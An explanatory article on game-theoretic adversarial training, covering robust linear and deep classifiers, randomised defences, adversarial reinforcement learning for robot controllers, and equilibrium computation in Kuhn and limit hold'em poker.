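$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\ 1-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

The problem is now an ordinary minimisation with no attacker, in which each unit of weight subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the score for the correct class. A unit of weight on the weak feature adds 0.2 to that score on average and subtracts 0.5, while a unit on the strong feature adds 1 and subtracts the same 0.5. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training and proved that it gives every non-robust feature zero weight. It solves the same min-max problem as alternating training, so alternating training fails to settle because of its alternating best responses, not its objective.

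An experiment compared alternating training with optimal adversarial training on synthetic data with 2,000 features, one of which matched the label 70% of the time. The others had a mean and standard deviation of 0.01, and the adversary's budget was 0.02, at the edge of the theorem's condition. These weak features are small, but each has the correct sign about 84% of the time, and together they identify the class almost perfectly. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data but 0% under attack. Optimal adversarial training scored 70% on both, the most that the strong feature allows, so the robust classifier was 30 percentage points less accurate on unaltered data.

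The second experiment used a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. With a budget of 64/255, optimal adversarial training reached about 80% robust accuracy by the tenth round, compared with 20% for alternating training. The weights in alternating training also changed almost three times as much from round to round. With a budget of 96/255, robust accuracy was about 50% for optimal adversarial training and 0% for alternating training. With a budget of 128/255, it was 0% for both methods.

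### What carries over to deep networks

In the MNIST experiment, each round consisted of one attack followed by five gradient steps (small adjustments of the weights). Balcan and colleagues also varied the number of steps. With one step per attack, the two methods were about equally robust. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training by 10 percentage points, and three steps lowered it by almost 20.

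A line of calculus explains the result for a single step, which they call surprising. At the weights for which the attacker computed the shifts, the hinge loss on the attacked data has slope $-yx_i+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$ with respect to each weight $w_i$, wherever the loss is positive. The objective of optimal adversarial training has the same slope there, so the first step after each attack is the same in both methods. Later steps respond to an attack computed for earlier weights, and the more of these steps there are, the closer the defender comes to a full best response.

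The usual training loop for deep networks also recomputes the attack before every weight update. The non-convergence theorem is therefore weak evidence that standard adversarial training cycles, though it is a good reason not to train for long against a stored set of attacks. The correspondence isn't exact, because the search for a deep network's worst perturbation is only approximate. Balcan and colleagues leave to future work the case where the attack has no exact formula.

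Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AT-Field* that deep classifiers don't rely on independent features, and look for cycling between training images instead. The images are the players in their game, and each pulls the weights towards a lower loss for its own batch. Images in the same batch share one loss, so they don't conflict. But if the network represents two images from different batches almost identically and they have different labels, an update that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other, and the weights may go back and forth. Adversarial training should make such pairs more common, since a successful attack on a picture of a cat makes the network represent it much like a picture of a dog.

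This argument doesn't prove that training cycles. It treats each batch's loss as linear near the current weights, and batches also conflict in ordinary training, where small enough steps still reduce the total loss.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose using conflicting images in the same update. For each attacked image, their method finds the unaltered training image that the network represents most similarly, and adds that image's loss with a weight of 0.1. They added this to an existing fast training method and tested a small network on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 82.25% to 83.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, rose from 48.33% to 48.58%. Another method in their comparison reached 48.60% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, clean accuracy rose by about two points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.61% to 26.51%. Training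 required 20–50% more computation.

If cycling were a main obstacle to robustness, removing it should help more than this. On both datasets, clean accuracy rose more than accuracy under AutoAttack, as one would expect from extra training on unaltered images. When Xu and colleagues increased the weight of these images to 0.5, clean accuracy rose to 87.84% but accuracy under AutoAttack dropped to 40.54%. The matching still seems to help, because results fell back to the level of existing methods when they chose the extra images at random.

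### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) criticise the usual objective in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The classification error, which counts each answer as right or wrong, is what ultimately matters. Because this count has no useful slope, training replaces it with a smooth loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suitably scaled, this loss is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can limit the error by minimising the loss. Maximising the loss does not assure the attacker of an error, because the loss can be high while the answer is still correct.

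In a ten-class version of their example, one perturbation leaves 11% probability on the correct class, 9% on one other class and 10% on each of the remaining eight. The answer is still correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. A second perturbation leaves 49% on the correct class and puts 51% on a wrong one, which makes the answer wrong but gives a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore chooses the first perturbation and fails, even though the second would have succeeded.

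In their alternative, the attacker maximises the margin by which some wrong class outscores the correct one. For ten classes, this takes nine searches, one for each wrong class, and the attacker keeps the best result. If the largest possible margin is positive, the perturbation that achieves it fools the network. If not, no allowed perturbation does. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy on the attacked images. Because the two sides now optimise different quantities, the training game is no longer zero-sum, though the underlying contest over classification errors still is. The problem doesn't arise with only two classes, as in the linear game, because the loss then increases with the wrong class's margin.

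Robey and colleagues compared this method with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using ten attack steps for each method and testing both with a strengthened version of PGD. Robust accuracy peaked at 44.32% for the new method and 44.36% for the standard one. By the end of training, it had fallen to 42.62% for the standard method but only to 44.12% for the new one. The new objective nearly eliminated robust overfitting but did not raise peak robustness. The researchers conclude that the wrong loss causes robust overfitting, but the earlier finding that it also disappears when the learning rate stays constant suggests that the loss is not the whole explanation.

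When used to attack finished networks, the margin search came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on all nine leading networks tested, with far fewer steps. But one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which also targets each wrong class, did as well or very slightly better on every network, so tests of robustness had already largely corrected the flaw. The new guarantee for the attacker also depends on finding the largest margin, and that search is still approximate for a deep network.

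### Whether a classifier should randomise

An equilibrium is pure if neither side randomises. The linear game has a pure equilibrium, but in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that a similar game has none. In that game, the defender may choose any classifier with a continuous score, and the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each point moved or for the distance moved.

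Suppose the attacker incurs a penalty for each point it moves. The best attack then moves only the points it can push across the classifier's boundary. It moves all the correctly classified positive examples near the boundary to the other side, which leaves a strip containing only negative examples. The defender's best response is to label this strip negative. That moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. This repeats after every attack, so no pair of fixed strategies is stable.

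Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that a pure equilibrium can exist when the attacker faces no penalty. In their example, the two classes follow normal distributions, and the attacker shifts every point towards the boundary by the full budget, whether or not this achieves anything. The defender can do no better than leave the boundary where it is. They call this equilibrium pathological because a real attacker has limited resources and wants to avoid detection. The attacker in Balcan and colleagues' work also faces no penalty, as in the usual robustness tests.

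Meunier and colleagues kept attacks unpenalised and let both sides randomise, so it no longer matters who commits first. Strategies arbitrarily close to equilibrium therefore always exist, and an exact equilibrium exists under further conditions on the classifiers and the loss. In their example of three points on a line, where tossing a coin between two classifiers reduces the worst-case error from 1 to 3/4, the attacker has to toss a coin too. If the attacker always pushed the middle point to the right, the defender could pick the classifier that this doesn't fool and reduce the error to 1/2.

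They also proved that the order doesn't matter even for a deterministic classifier if the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters and the set of permitted parameters is convex. The linear game meets both conditions, so its defender doesn't need to randomise. But classification error is not convex, and neither is a deep network's loss as a function of its weights, so randomising might help in those cases. Meunier and colleagues note that some deterministic classifier is optimal whenever the classes are far enough apart, but they leave open exactly when randomising is necessary.

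### What randomising gained in practice

Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially, then used ordinary training for a second network on images that fooled the first. For each image, the defence used the second network with probability 0.2 and the first otherwise. On CIFAR-10, this mixture classified 55% of images correctly under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. On clean images, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the adversarially trained network.

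Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the gain disappeared under a better attack. The adapted PGD had followed the average of the two networks' gradients, which amounts to attacking a third classifier that the defence never uses. The resulting perturbation may fool neither network, even when each is easy to fool separately. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defence is most likely to use, and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the expected accuracy. Under this attack, the mixture was less robust than a single adversarially trained network.

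Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under attack. Let $r$ be the share of examples on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but no single perturbation fools both. Mixing helps if and only if

$$r>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

The best mixture then uses each classifier with equal probability and has an error of $(\eta_1+\eta_2-r)/2$. Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier. In the three-point example, both classifiers have an error of 1 under attack and $r$ is 1/2, so the mixture has an error of 3/4. The second network in the mixture of Pinot and colleagues had no robustness, which made $|\eta_1-\eta_2|$ large and the condition hard to meet. Even for two equally robust networks, $r$ tends to be small,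 because perturbations that fool one network often fool another. If both have an error of 50% and $r$ is 10%, mixing reduces the error only to 45%.

Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks against attacks on the whole mixture. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was a little over one point higher than with one adversarially trained network, but training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They measured robust accuracy with an adapted PGD-style attack the year before Dbouk and Shanbhag published their attack, so even that gain is uncertain.

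Randomising may be more useful for saving computation. A defence that averages several networks has to run all of them on every image, while one that picks a network at random runs only that network. Dbouk and Shanbhag's method, developed from their theory, matches the robustness of adversarial training and of an averaged ensemble with a fraction of the computation.

For classifiers that add random noise to their input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that the defender can draw a set of noise samples in advance and reuse them for every image. With enough samples, the resulting deterministic classifier very probably has nearly the same error under attack as the original. It also gives the same image the same label every time, which the paper describes as desirable for critical decisions.

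## A robot controller trained against an invented opponent

A robot's controller sets the motors many times a second. Each action changes the position from which the next one starts, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. A small disturbance can therefore end in a fall many steps later. Engineers often train controllers in simulation by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward, such as a reward for walking forward without falling. But no simulator reproduces the real robot exactly, so a policy that depends on the simulated weight or friction may fail on a real floor.

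Robust control, an older branch of engineering, deals with this by inventing an opponent. In H∞ ("H-infinity") control, the designer imagines that an adversary chooses the disturbances, and looks for a controller that keeps their effect on performance small relative to their size. This makes the task a two-player zero-sum game. The guarantees are strong, but *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that these games are intractable for all but low-dimensional systems. For larger systems, researchers train the adversary along with the controller.

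### An adversary that pushes

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argued that modelling errors act like extra forces. A floor with more friction than the simulated one, for example, pushes back harder on a sliding foot. Their method, known as RARL, works like this:

1. Create two small neural networks with random weights, one for the controller and one for the adversary.
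2. Run the simulation with both acting at every step. Both observe the robot's true state. The controller drives the joints, and the adversary pushes on chosen parts of the body.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and update the controller several times to raise the total reward.
4. Hold the controller fixed and update the adversary several times to lower that reward.
5. Go back to step 2.

The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and moving four simple robots forward. The adversary could push the one-legged Hopper only on its foot, and the two-legged HalfCheetah on its torso and both feet. The limit on the adversary's force sets the threat model. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and if the limit is too high, the controller always fails and learns nothing.

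Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task with RARL and 50 with ordinary training. Even without disturbances, the average RARL controller did better than the ordinary one on all four robots. The gap between the best controllers was smaller. RARL's best scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah against 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, but scored slightly lower on Hopper and Swimmer. The researchers then froze the controllers and trained a new adversary against each. The RARL controllers lost less reward than the ordinary ones, and were more robust to changes in mass and friction.

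The improvement under changes in torso mass is an experimental finding about transfer to conditions outside the threat model. The minimax objective alone does not explain it, because no push on Hopper's foot exactly reproduces a heavier torso.

### When nature chooses the dynamics

A more direct way to represent an uncertain simulator is to let the adversary choose the laws of motion. A Markov decision process describes a task with one agent by giving, for every state and action, the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer specifies only a set $U(s,a)$ of possible probabilities for each state $s$ and action $a$, and nature picks the worst. The agent still sees the true state. (With several agents, nature becomes an additional opponent for each of them.)

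If nature can choose separately for every state and action, the worst case has a solution state by state:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{P\in U(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the agent can guarantee from state $s$, $R$ is the reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count less. To compute $V$, one finds the worst probabilities for each action, picks the action whose worst case is best, and repeats this for all states until the values stop changing.

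The condition is called rectangularity, and it often fails. Suppose the floor's friction is unknown but the same everywhere. The friction in one state then determines the friction in all the others, but the equation solves each state separately, so it allows the floor to be slippery whenever the robot brakes and sticky whenever it slides. No such floor exists, so the equation doesn't give the true worst case. The computed value is still a safe lower bound, but the policy may be far too cautious.

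### An adversary that falsifies observations

An attacker may also tamper only with the robot's sensors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the policy some state from a set $B(s)$, such as all readings within the sensor's margin of error. The policy acts on the false reading, but the robot moves from its true state.

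When the policy is fixed, finding the worst attack is an ordinary decision process in which the adversary's action is to choose the reading the policy sees. The adversary knows the true state and can choose a reading for each one. The policy sees only the reading, which may come from several true states, so an action that suits one of them may be wrong in another.

A small example in the paper has three states and two actions. In state 1, only action 2 earns a point, and it leads to state 2. In states 2 and 3, only action 1 earns a point, and it never leads back to state 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The adversary may show any state in place of any other.

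| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin every time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always take action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The coin is better if the robot starts in state 1, and always taking action 1 is better if it starts elsewhere. No stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current reading, is best in every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must always take action 1 there. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes take action 2 after some reading, and the adversary can then show the robot that reading in states 2 and 3. A designer who knows how often the robot starts in each state can still compare policies by their average reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also suggest policies that use the history of readings.

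As a practical defence, they penalised the policy during training if an allowed change to the reading changed its action much. They proved that the loss of value under attack is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that an allowed change can cause. The constant is so large that the bound mainly serves to motivate the penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is about 19,800, although no policy can lose more than 100 in value.

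The table shows average rewards for two simulated robots, with the strongest of five attacks on each controller.

| Training | Walker2d, no attack | Walker2d, attacked | Humanoid, no attack | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,620 | 914 | 5,271 | 884 |
| Adversarial, half of steps attacked | −11 | −12 | 234 | 98 |
| Penalty on changed actions | 4,912 | 2,468 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

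Adversarial training copied from image classification ruined both controllers. This may be partly because the attack used in training looked for readings that resemble bad situations rather than readings that trigger bad actions. The attack was also a poor test of robustness. It left the ordinary Walker2d controller with a reward of 4,589, while an attack that first learned the value of each action cut the reward to 914.

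Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so one can also train a network to do it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) does this and alternates between training the adversary and the controller, as in RARL.

### Perturbations linked over time

The adversaries so far can push hard to the left at one moment and hard to the right at the next. Real wind doesn't behave like that. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a second limit. Each perturbation $p_t$, whether to the readings or to the actions, must satisfy

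$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ was usually a fifth of $\varepsilon$. Swinging from a full push one way to a full push the other way then takes ten steps.

Every attack that meets both limits also meets the first, so a policy's exact guarantee for the first limit would also cover attacks that meet both. Yet a leading controller trained against unlinked perturbations kept its balance under those but tended to fall to one side under linked ones. Its training had evidently missed dangerous attacks within its own threat model. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra limit helps an attacker by narrowing the search, and that steady pressure in one direction is harder to resist than alternating pressure.

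Their method, GRAD, trains a growing set of controllers and adversaries and returns a mixture of controllers that is close to equilibrium. On five simulated robots, it was more robust than earlier methods to both kinds of attack. The convergence proof assumes a finite number of actions, but these robots' motors accept any value in a range.

### A system that alternating training destabilises

RARL alternates between the two players, much as the guard and the thief did. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and costs are quadratic. In their smallest example, the state is a single number $x$, such as a distance from the target. The controller corrects in proportion to $x$ with strength $k$,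 and the adversary pushes in proportion to $x$ with strength $\ell$. Each step then gives

$$x_{t+1}=(2.7-0.45k+0.15\ell)\,x_t,\qquad \text{cost}=(1+k^2-2.07\,\ell^2)\,x_t^2.$$

The controller minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary for pushing. The system is stable, meaning $x$ shrinks towards zero, if the first bracket is between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is at $k=5.50$ and $\ell=0.88$, where the first bracket is 0.36.

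Suppose training starts at $k=4.6$ with no adversary. The bracket is 0.63, so the system is stable. The adversary then trains against this controller. At $\ell=2.47$ the bracket reaches 1 and $x$ stops shrinking. Each step now adds $22.2x^2$ to the controller's loss, while the adversary's penalty is only $12.6x^2$. The adversary's total net gain grows without limit, so it has no best response, and training drives the system into instability.

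Starting at $k=6.6$ avoids this problem but leads to another. The controller now overcorrects, and the adversary's best response is a finite push, $\ell=-2.56$, that worsens the overshoot. When the controller trains against this fixed push, it can save effort by correcting less, because the push already moves $x$ in the same direction as the correction. As $k$ falls to 2.92, the bracket rises to 1, and the adversary's fee of $13.6x^2$ exceeds the controller's own cost of $9.5x^2$. The recorded cost then falls without limit while the system becomes unstable. Without the adversary, this controller would let $x$ grow by 38% a step.

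Zhang, Hu and Başar attribute the first failure to a poor starting controller and the second to updating each side for too long. A controller is robustly stabilising if even the worst disturbance has a limited effect, which in H∞ terms means that a certain ratio of cost to disturbance stays below 1. In this example, any $k$ from about 3.78 to 8.22 stabilises the system when there is no disturbance, but only values from about 4.95 to 6.66 are robustly stabilising. At $k=4.6$, the ratio is 1.33. The researchers first adjusted the controller to bring the ratio below 1, then introduced the adversary. Alternating single updates to the controller and the adversary then converged quickly to the equilibrium.

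They also proved that a different schedule works for all such linear-quadratic systems under standard assumptions. After every small step by the controller, the adversary trains until it finds its best response. If the controller is robustly stabilising at the start, it stays so throughout, and the error after $N$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$. There is no comparable proof for neural networks controlling a walking robot.

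### Letting the controller move first

This schedule treats the controller as the side that commits first, which matches how people use controllers: they finish training and then meet the world. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, build this order into the update itself. If $\theta$ stands for the controller's weights, $\psi$ for the adversary's, $f$ for the controller's expected reward and $r^*(\theta)$ for the adversary's best response, the controller follows

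$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{dr^*(\theta)}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}.$$

The first term is the ordinary update, which treats the adversary as fixed, and the second accounts for how the adversary's response will change. If leaning left saves energy, the first term moves the controller towards leaning left, and the second subtracts what the adversary would then gain by pushing left. Computing the second term requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights, so the method needs a lot of computation for large networks.

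Huang and colleagues also change the adversary's goal. An adversary that only minimises the controller's reward may make the task impossible, which teaches the controller nothing. Theirs maximises

$$\alpha\,(-\text{controller's reward})+(1-\alpha)\,(\text{best reward any controller could earn}).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary looks for the disturbance with the largest gap between the reward that was possible and the reward the controller earned. Suppose one disturbance leaves 100 points available, of which the controller earns 60, and another leaves 20, of which it earns 10. A zero-sum adversary picks the second because the controller earns less there, while the new adversary picks the first because the gap is 40 points instead of 10. The controller gets more useful practice, but its training no longer aims to raise the lowest reward it might receive.

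The first test was a car merging onto a highway while the adversary controlled a rival driver. When a zero-sum adversary made three updates for each update the car made, the adversary learned to block the lane within about 20 iterations. The car then hit the end of the ramp every time and never recovered. With $\alpha=0.5$ and the new update, the car learned to merge and immediately move to the far lane. In the second test, landing a spacecraft whose engines respond late, $\alpha$ values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked best. The controllers were not robust at $\alpha=0$ and were too cautious at 0.6 and 1.

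Three adversary updates per step were too many in the highway driving task, although the linear-quadratic proof allows any number. In the linear system, the adversary is penalised for every push, and starting from a robustly stabilising controller keeps its best response finite. The rival driver on the highway faces no penalty for blocking the lane.

### Restraining the adversary in 2026

Recent work still focuses on this imbalance. *Taming the Adversary* attributes RARL's instability to an adversary that learns faster than the controller. The same team had earlier penalised the adversary for large disturbances and adjusted the penalty during training. Their new method trains on a ratio of cost to disturbance, as in H∞ control, and leaves the reward unchanged.

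Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, discourage attacks on a robot that is already falling. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

$$r_{\text{adversary}}=-\big(r_{\text{controller}}+R(s)\big),$$

where $R(s)$ is a measure of risk that grows as the torso drops below a set height, for example, or the robot slows down too much. The adversary therefore loses reward when the robot is in a dangerous state. Because the controller does not receive the risk term, the game is no longer zero-sum, and an equilibrium no longer guarantees the controller a minimum reward. This differs from the older meaning of risk-sensitive learning. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses the fact that maximising an exponential utility, a standard way to express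 aversion to risk, is equivalent to playing a zero-sum game against a hypothetical adversary.

RACER's other change is to penalise disagreement between its critics, two networks that each estimate how much future reward an action will bring. Training uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the reward. Under attack, the estimates drift apart, so the lower one is often much too low. The penalty is on the squared difference between the two estimates, scaled to their typical size.

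Wu and colleagues tested the finished controllers by freezing them and continuing to train an adversary against each. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over five runs.

| Task | RARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 299.9 ± 46.7 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 190.1 ± 190.7 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

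RACER has the higher average on all four tasks, but the evidence is weak because there were only five runs and their scores varied widely. The difference of 42 points on Walker-Run is about 1.4 times its standard error. The attacks may also have been mild, since an ordinary controller that faced no adversary scored 260.9 on Walker-Run and 498.5 on Cartpole-Balance, almost the same as RARL under attack.

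The number of adversaries trained also matters. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a controller against a group of adversaries and updates only the few that currently do the most damage. When the researchers updated the whole group instead, they were surprised to find that the controller did badly even against the most damaging adversary in that group.

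### Choosing a controller during deployment

The methods described so far fix the defence before the robot meets its first real disturbance. A single controller prepared for the worst case may be needlessly cautious when disturbances are mild. An alternative is to keep several controllers and choose among them based on their performance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues mention an earlier method of this kind, in which a master policy detects an adversary and switches between a few other policies.

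The theory of regret indicates how quickly such a choice can improve. Suppose there are ten controllers, and each run earns a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator could see after every run what all ten would have earned, the weighting rule of Freund and Schapire would keep the average reward within 0.07 of the best single controller's after 1,000 runs. A real robot shows only the result of the controller it used. Exp3, a standard rule for that case, chooses at random and gives more weight to rare results. For $n$ controllers and $T$ runs, its expected shortfall per run is at most

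$$\sqrt{\frac{2n\ln n}{T}},$$

which is 0.21 after 1,000 runs and 0.07 after 10,000. These bounds assume that the disturbances don't depend on which controllers the robot used earlier. They also compare the robot only with the controllers in the set, so if all ten fall over in a steady side wind, choosing well among them does not help.

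## Poker programs that compute an equilibrium

The rules of poker specify everything an opponent may do, whereas nobody can list everything that might push a robot over. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. For one version that people play for money, researchers have computed a strategy very close to equilibrium and measured how much a perfect opponent could win from it. The strategy has to randomise because the cards are hidden, and a player who bets only with strong cards shows the opponent when to fold.

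### Bluffing with three cards

Kuhn poker, published by the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1950, uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without a bet. The second player can call a bet by matching it, or fold and lose the pot. After a check, the second player can check or bet, and the first player must answer a bet by calling or folding. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

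The table gives the equilibrium probabilities, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | $\alpha$ | 0 | $3\alpha$ |
| First player checks, then calls a bet | 0 | $1/3+\alpha$ | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls an opening bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each fraction leaves the opponent indifferent between two actions. Suppose the first player holds the jack. Checking loses one chip, whatever happens next. A bet loses two chips to a king, which always calls. If a queen calls with probability $c$, the bet earns on average

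$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\big[-2c+(1-c)\big]=-\tfrac12-\tfrac32c,$$

which equals −1 when $c=1/3$. If queens called less often, the first player could profit by bluffing with every jack.

The bluffs work the same way. The first player bets with a king three times as often as with a jack, so an opponent who calls with a queen wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise. Calling therefore loses one chip on average, the same as folding.

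With both players at equilibrium, the first loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, about 0.056. The first player has an equilibrium strategy that never bluffs ($\alpha=0$), but it also requires checking every king. The second player must bluff. If the second player never bets a jack but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy, the first player can fold every queen to a bet and open with a bet on every king. The first player then wins 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the second player loses 1/9 of a chip per hand by never bluffing.

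In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) calculated results for a "nit", an overcautious player who bets and calls only with kings. Averaged over the two seats, a best response wins 0.25 chips per hand from the nit, while the equilibrium strategy wins nothing. The nit takes only actions that an equilibrium player sometimes takes, and those actions all do equally well against an equilibrium opponent. For the same reason, a "maniac" who bets every jack and calls with every queen also breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, but loses 0.25 chips per hand to a best response.

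### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Larger games need an algorithm to find these probabilities. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in 2007, has two copies of a program play each other and keeps a separate record of regret for every decision point. A decision point includes everything the player knows at that moment, such as "I hold a queen and my opponent has bet". One round goes like this:

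1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions at every decision point.
2. For each action, calculate its expected payoff if both players otherwise keep to their current strategies. Weight this by the probability that the deal and the opponent's play lead to that point.
3. Subtract the weighted payoff of the current mixture of actions from that of each single action, and add the difference to the action's running total, $R_t(a)$.
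4. Set the next round's probabilities in proportion to the positive totals:

$$p_{t+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R_t(a),0)}{\sum_b\max(R_t(b),0)}.$$

5. If no total is positive, use equal probabilities. Return to step 2.

The formula in step 4 is called regret matching. The method is called counterfactual because the weight in step 2 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the decision point, as if the player had been trying to get there. If the weight included that probability, a player who had stopped playing toward a decision point would learn nothing more about it.

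In the first round everyone acts at random, so a first player holding a jack earns −0.5 on average by opening with a bet, −1.25 by checking and −0.875 with the even mixture. The totals are therefore +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. (The weight is the same in every round, so it cancels.) In the second round the player always bets with the jack. But the opponent has also learned and now calls with every queen and king, so betting earns −2 and checking would have earned −1. The total for checking rises by 1 to 0.625 and the total for betting stays at 0.375, so in the third round the player bets the jack with probability 0.375.

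These probabilities may keep swinging, but their average approaches equilibrium. A player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. Regret matching keeps each of these from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds. With $N$ decision points, at most $A$ actions at each and a range of payoffs $\Delta$, the average regret after $T$ rounds is at most

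$$\frac{\Delta\,N\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

As this shrinks for both players, their average strategies become less exploitable, by the same calculation as for the guard and the thief. At each decision point, the average has to give more weight to rounds in which the player was more likely to reach that point.

### Limit hold'em

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards and shares up to five public ones, and there are four rounds of betting. The limit version fixes the size of the bets and caps the number of raises. The two-player limit game has about $3\times10^{14}$ decision points, or $1.4\times10^{13}$ after merging those that differ only by symmetry, such as a swap of suits.

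In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a near-equilibrium strategy for this game. They computed it with CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative totals to zero after every round, so an action that looked bad early on can return as soon as it proves useful. In the jack example, checking would have started the second round at 0 instead of −0.375, and the third-round probability of a bluff would have been 27% instead of 37.5%. The computation ran for 1,579 rounds on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. It took 68.5 days and used about 11 terabytes of disk space, even with compression.

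The general bound on regret is useless at this scale because it grows with the number of decision points. The researchers also kept the latest strategy instead of the average, because its exploitability had fallen steadily in practice. The evidence that the finished strategy is close to equilibrium comes from a separate calculation of the best response to it. On average, a perfect opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards.

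The researchers imagined someone who plays the best response to the program for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Over those roughly 61 million hands, the player would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, with a standard deviation of about 39,000 due to luck. Even this player would have roughly a one in twenty chance of finishing behind, so the researchers call the game "essentially" solved.

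Cepheus also went online, where anyone could play it and inspect its strategy. Visitors played 3.6 million hands and lost an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Among those who had played at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 87 thousandths per hand.

Researchers also tested older programs against Cepheus. Many were highly exploitable but lost very little per hand. A match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and almost all of these programs lost less than that. One program from 2009 was more exploitable than its predecessor but did better against Cepheus.

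### Testing no-limit programs

In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any number of chips, and the competition version has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Programs of the 2010s solved a smaller model of the game. They grouped similar cards, allowed only a few bet sizes, ran CFR on the result, and matched each real situation to the nearest one in the model. Nobody could compute a full best response to these programs, so researchers ranked them by playing them against each other.

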